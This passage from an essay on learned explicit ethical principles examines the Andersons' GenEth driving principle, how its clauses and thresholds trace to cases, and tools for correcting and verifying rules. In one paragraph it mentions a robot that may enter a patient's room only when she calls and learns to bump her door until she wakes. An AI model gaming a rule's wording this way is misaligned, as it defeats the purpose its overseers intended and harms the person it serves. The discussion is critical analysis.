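The Andersons link the collision clause to only one case, the one about the bale of hay. In that case, taking control is one degree better on collisions and four degrees better on preventing harm, so the harm clause covers it too. The other four clauses agree with all six cases on their own, but deleting the collision clause would change the verdict in 4,184 of the 18,225 combinations (23%), always from a tie to a ranking that favours the action worse on collisions. The bale of hay case doesn't show whether the ethicist would want that change, because the ethicist may have been thinking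 only of the driver's safety.

(Two of the published links also appear to be swapped. The Andersons trace the driver who changes lanes to clause 4 and the driver who greatly exceeds the speed limit to clause 5, but in the printed order each case satisfies only the other clause. Their diagram may number the clauses differently.)

The numbers in a clause can be even harder to trace. The last clause sets four minimums, and this table compares each with the lowest value that would still agree with all six cases if the other numbers stayed the same.

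| Duty | Published minimum | Loosest minimum that fits | Case that rules out anything looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane | −1 | −1 | The driver weaves in and out of the lane |
| Driver's autonomy | −1 | −1 | The driver moves into a clear lane |
| Speed limit | −1 | −3 | The driver greatly exceeds the limit |
| Preventing harm | −1 | −1 | A person is in front of the car |

The minimum for speed affects what the car does. Suppose a driver is moderately over the limit, so that taking control is two degrees better on speed and two degrees worse on autonomy. The car takes control if the minimum is −1, as published, but the two actions tie if it is −2 or −3. No ethicist judged a case that would settle this, so tracing the clause to its cases won't explain the car's decision.

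The names of the duties can mislead readers too. "Prevention of collision" sounds as if it covers hitting a pedestrian, but in the case about the person in front of the car, both actions score 0 for it, because collisions in the Andersons' summary mean damage to vehicles. "Respect for driver autonomy" sounds as if it might distinguish a sober driver from a drunk one. In all six cases, though, taking control scores −1 and leaving the driver alone scores 1, so the scores record only which action the car takes. These scores are accurate, unlike the output of a detector that misses pedestrians, but readers may take the names to mean more than the data can support.

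Someone who writes a rule by hand could say whether "collision" includes pedestrians, and why moderate speeding justifies taking control. A reason also helps people decide when a rule shouldn't apply. For example, the robot that may enter a patient's bedroom at night only if she calls learns to bump into her door until she wakes up. If the rule's writer says it is meant to protect her sleep, anyone can see that the robot is defeating its purpose. Records of nurses who entered only when patients called would not show that purpose.

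Arnold and Scheutz, two of the researchers who argued for explicit norms, later raised this problem themselves. They write in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that a rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm, and that neither logic-based nor data-based machine ethics has tried to capture it. They add in *Extended Norms* (2022) that explicit norms may not be enough when people and robots have to work out together what to do.

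Authors aren't perfect sources of reasons either, because they may leave, forget, or give a reason that doesn't match what they wrote. Linked cases last longer, and people can rerun them after every revision to see whether any verdict has changed. Recording a reason with each judgement, as in Canavotto's method for keeping precedents consistent, is one way to keep the reasons along with the cases. If the ethicist had written "because the driver could die" beside the bale of hay, it would be clear that the case doesn't support the collision clause.

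### Making corrections

People can revise a single clause of an explicit principle without retraining a network, but even a small edit can have large effects, as deleting the collision clause would. And because GenEth relearns its clauses with each new case, a manual edit would presumably disappear unless someone also entered a case that required it.

Relearning can also change clauses the ethicist wasn't thinking about. Between the fourth case and the sixth, the clause protecting the driver's autonomy gained a condition about speed, and its condition about harm became stricter. GenEth displays the revised clauses in ordinary language, but the ethicist still has to notice what else has changed.

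Kasenberg and colleagues offer a better way to make corrections by letting people question the robot. In their shopping example, the robot can afford only one of the two items, and the user asks why it didn't take everything. The robot constructs a run in which it takes everything, compares this with what happened, and answers that taking everything would have broken more important rules. When the user asks for details, it describes the theft in the constructed run and names the rule against it.

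The user can also try out a correction before making it. If she asks the robot to suppose that it didn't have to leave with everything, it tells her which rules would remain, what it would have done and which rules it would have broken. If satisfied, she can tell it to make the change. This comes close to what defenders of explicit norms promise, because she can see a consequence of the new rule as well as its wording.

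However, the preview covers only one situation, so the user still has to think of the others. The robot also doesn't warn her about every conflict. In one sample conversation, she tells it that it must not leave the shop, and it agrees, although it already has a rule to leave with everything. When she asks for its rules, it lists both. To remove a rule, she has to state it exactly. The conversational system handles only simple norms with a single "always" or "eventually", so she couldn't use it to discuss the vacuuming norm from CleaningWorld, which needs "next" and "until". Kasenberg and colleagues present sample conversations but no tests of whether people understand a robot better after questioning it.

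### Does the agent use the principle?

If a robot chooses its actions by applying GenEth's clauses, people can read the clauses to see what drives its choices. A verifier can also try to prove that the robot's software applies them correctly. This is an advantage over a neural judge whose extracted rules match its judgments only most of the time.

Inspectability doesn't extend to every explicit norm that a learner produces. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz) explains how norm inference can work even when the observed agent acts strictly on reward functions. The method is therefore useful for describing many kinds of agent, but a norm can fit an agent's behaviour without playing any part in its decisions. Changing the written norm would then have no effect on what that agent does next.

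An agent that keeps learning can also move away from the rules people inspected. Costantini says that certifying such agents before deployment is useful but not sufficient, and proposes that they check their own behaviour while they run. She suggests that these checks could let an agent override built-in behaviour that violates ethical rules it has since learned. Someone who had read only the original rules couldn't foresee these overrides.

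### Letting a solver do the searching

Defenders can also reply that people don't need to foresee a rule's verdicts unaided, because a solver can answer questions that readers can't. *STLSat* (2026) describes earlier work that turned questions about signal temporal logic into satisfiability problems. These included whether a formula is always true, holds only vacuously, or is partly redundant. But *STLSat* reports no known tool that could identify which parts of such a formula conflict. Without one, people may know that a rule is faulty but not what to change.

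This reply is strongest when people can state precisely what they want. In Siu and colleagues' game, winning has an exact definition, so a computer could in principle have answered every question the participants got wrong. But Hurley and colleagues, who used a similar game, treated winning as a stand-in for intentions that are harder to define, such as completing a task safely. If nobody can write the intention down, a computer has nothing to compare the rule with, so a person has to judge the rule.

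A tool can still select what that person looks at. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which generates an example that satisfies a formula so that users can see whether it matches what they meant. Its developers found it helpful even though they already had backgrounds in logic, but that is only their own report. An example that looks right could also encourage the same premature approval that Siu and colleagues observed.

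Hurley and colleagues suggest generating edge cases instead, which are runs that only just satisfy the specification. For GenEth's principle, a tool could show an ethicist the parked car that nobody stops the driver from hitting, or the moderate speeder whose case depends on an arbitrary number. The ethicist would need to judge only those situations, without working out how five clauses interact. The apartment experiments offer some support for this, since people corrected the model's mistake more when a note pointed out the unusual case.

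Explicit learned principles restore part of the inspectability that a neural judge lacks. People can read them when they are short and their terms are clear, and machines can check them when their language is simple enough. But people may still not understand them. In the experiments, people often misjudged what explicit rules allowed, even when the rules were in plain English. Before claiming that its staff understand a learned principle, a hospital should test them on situations they haven't seen, especially ones where the principle gives the wrong answer.
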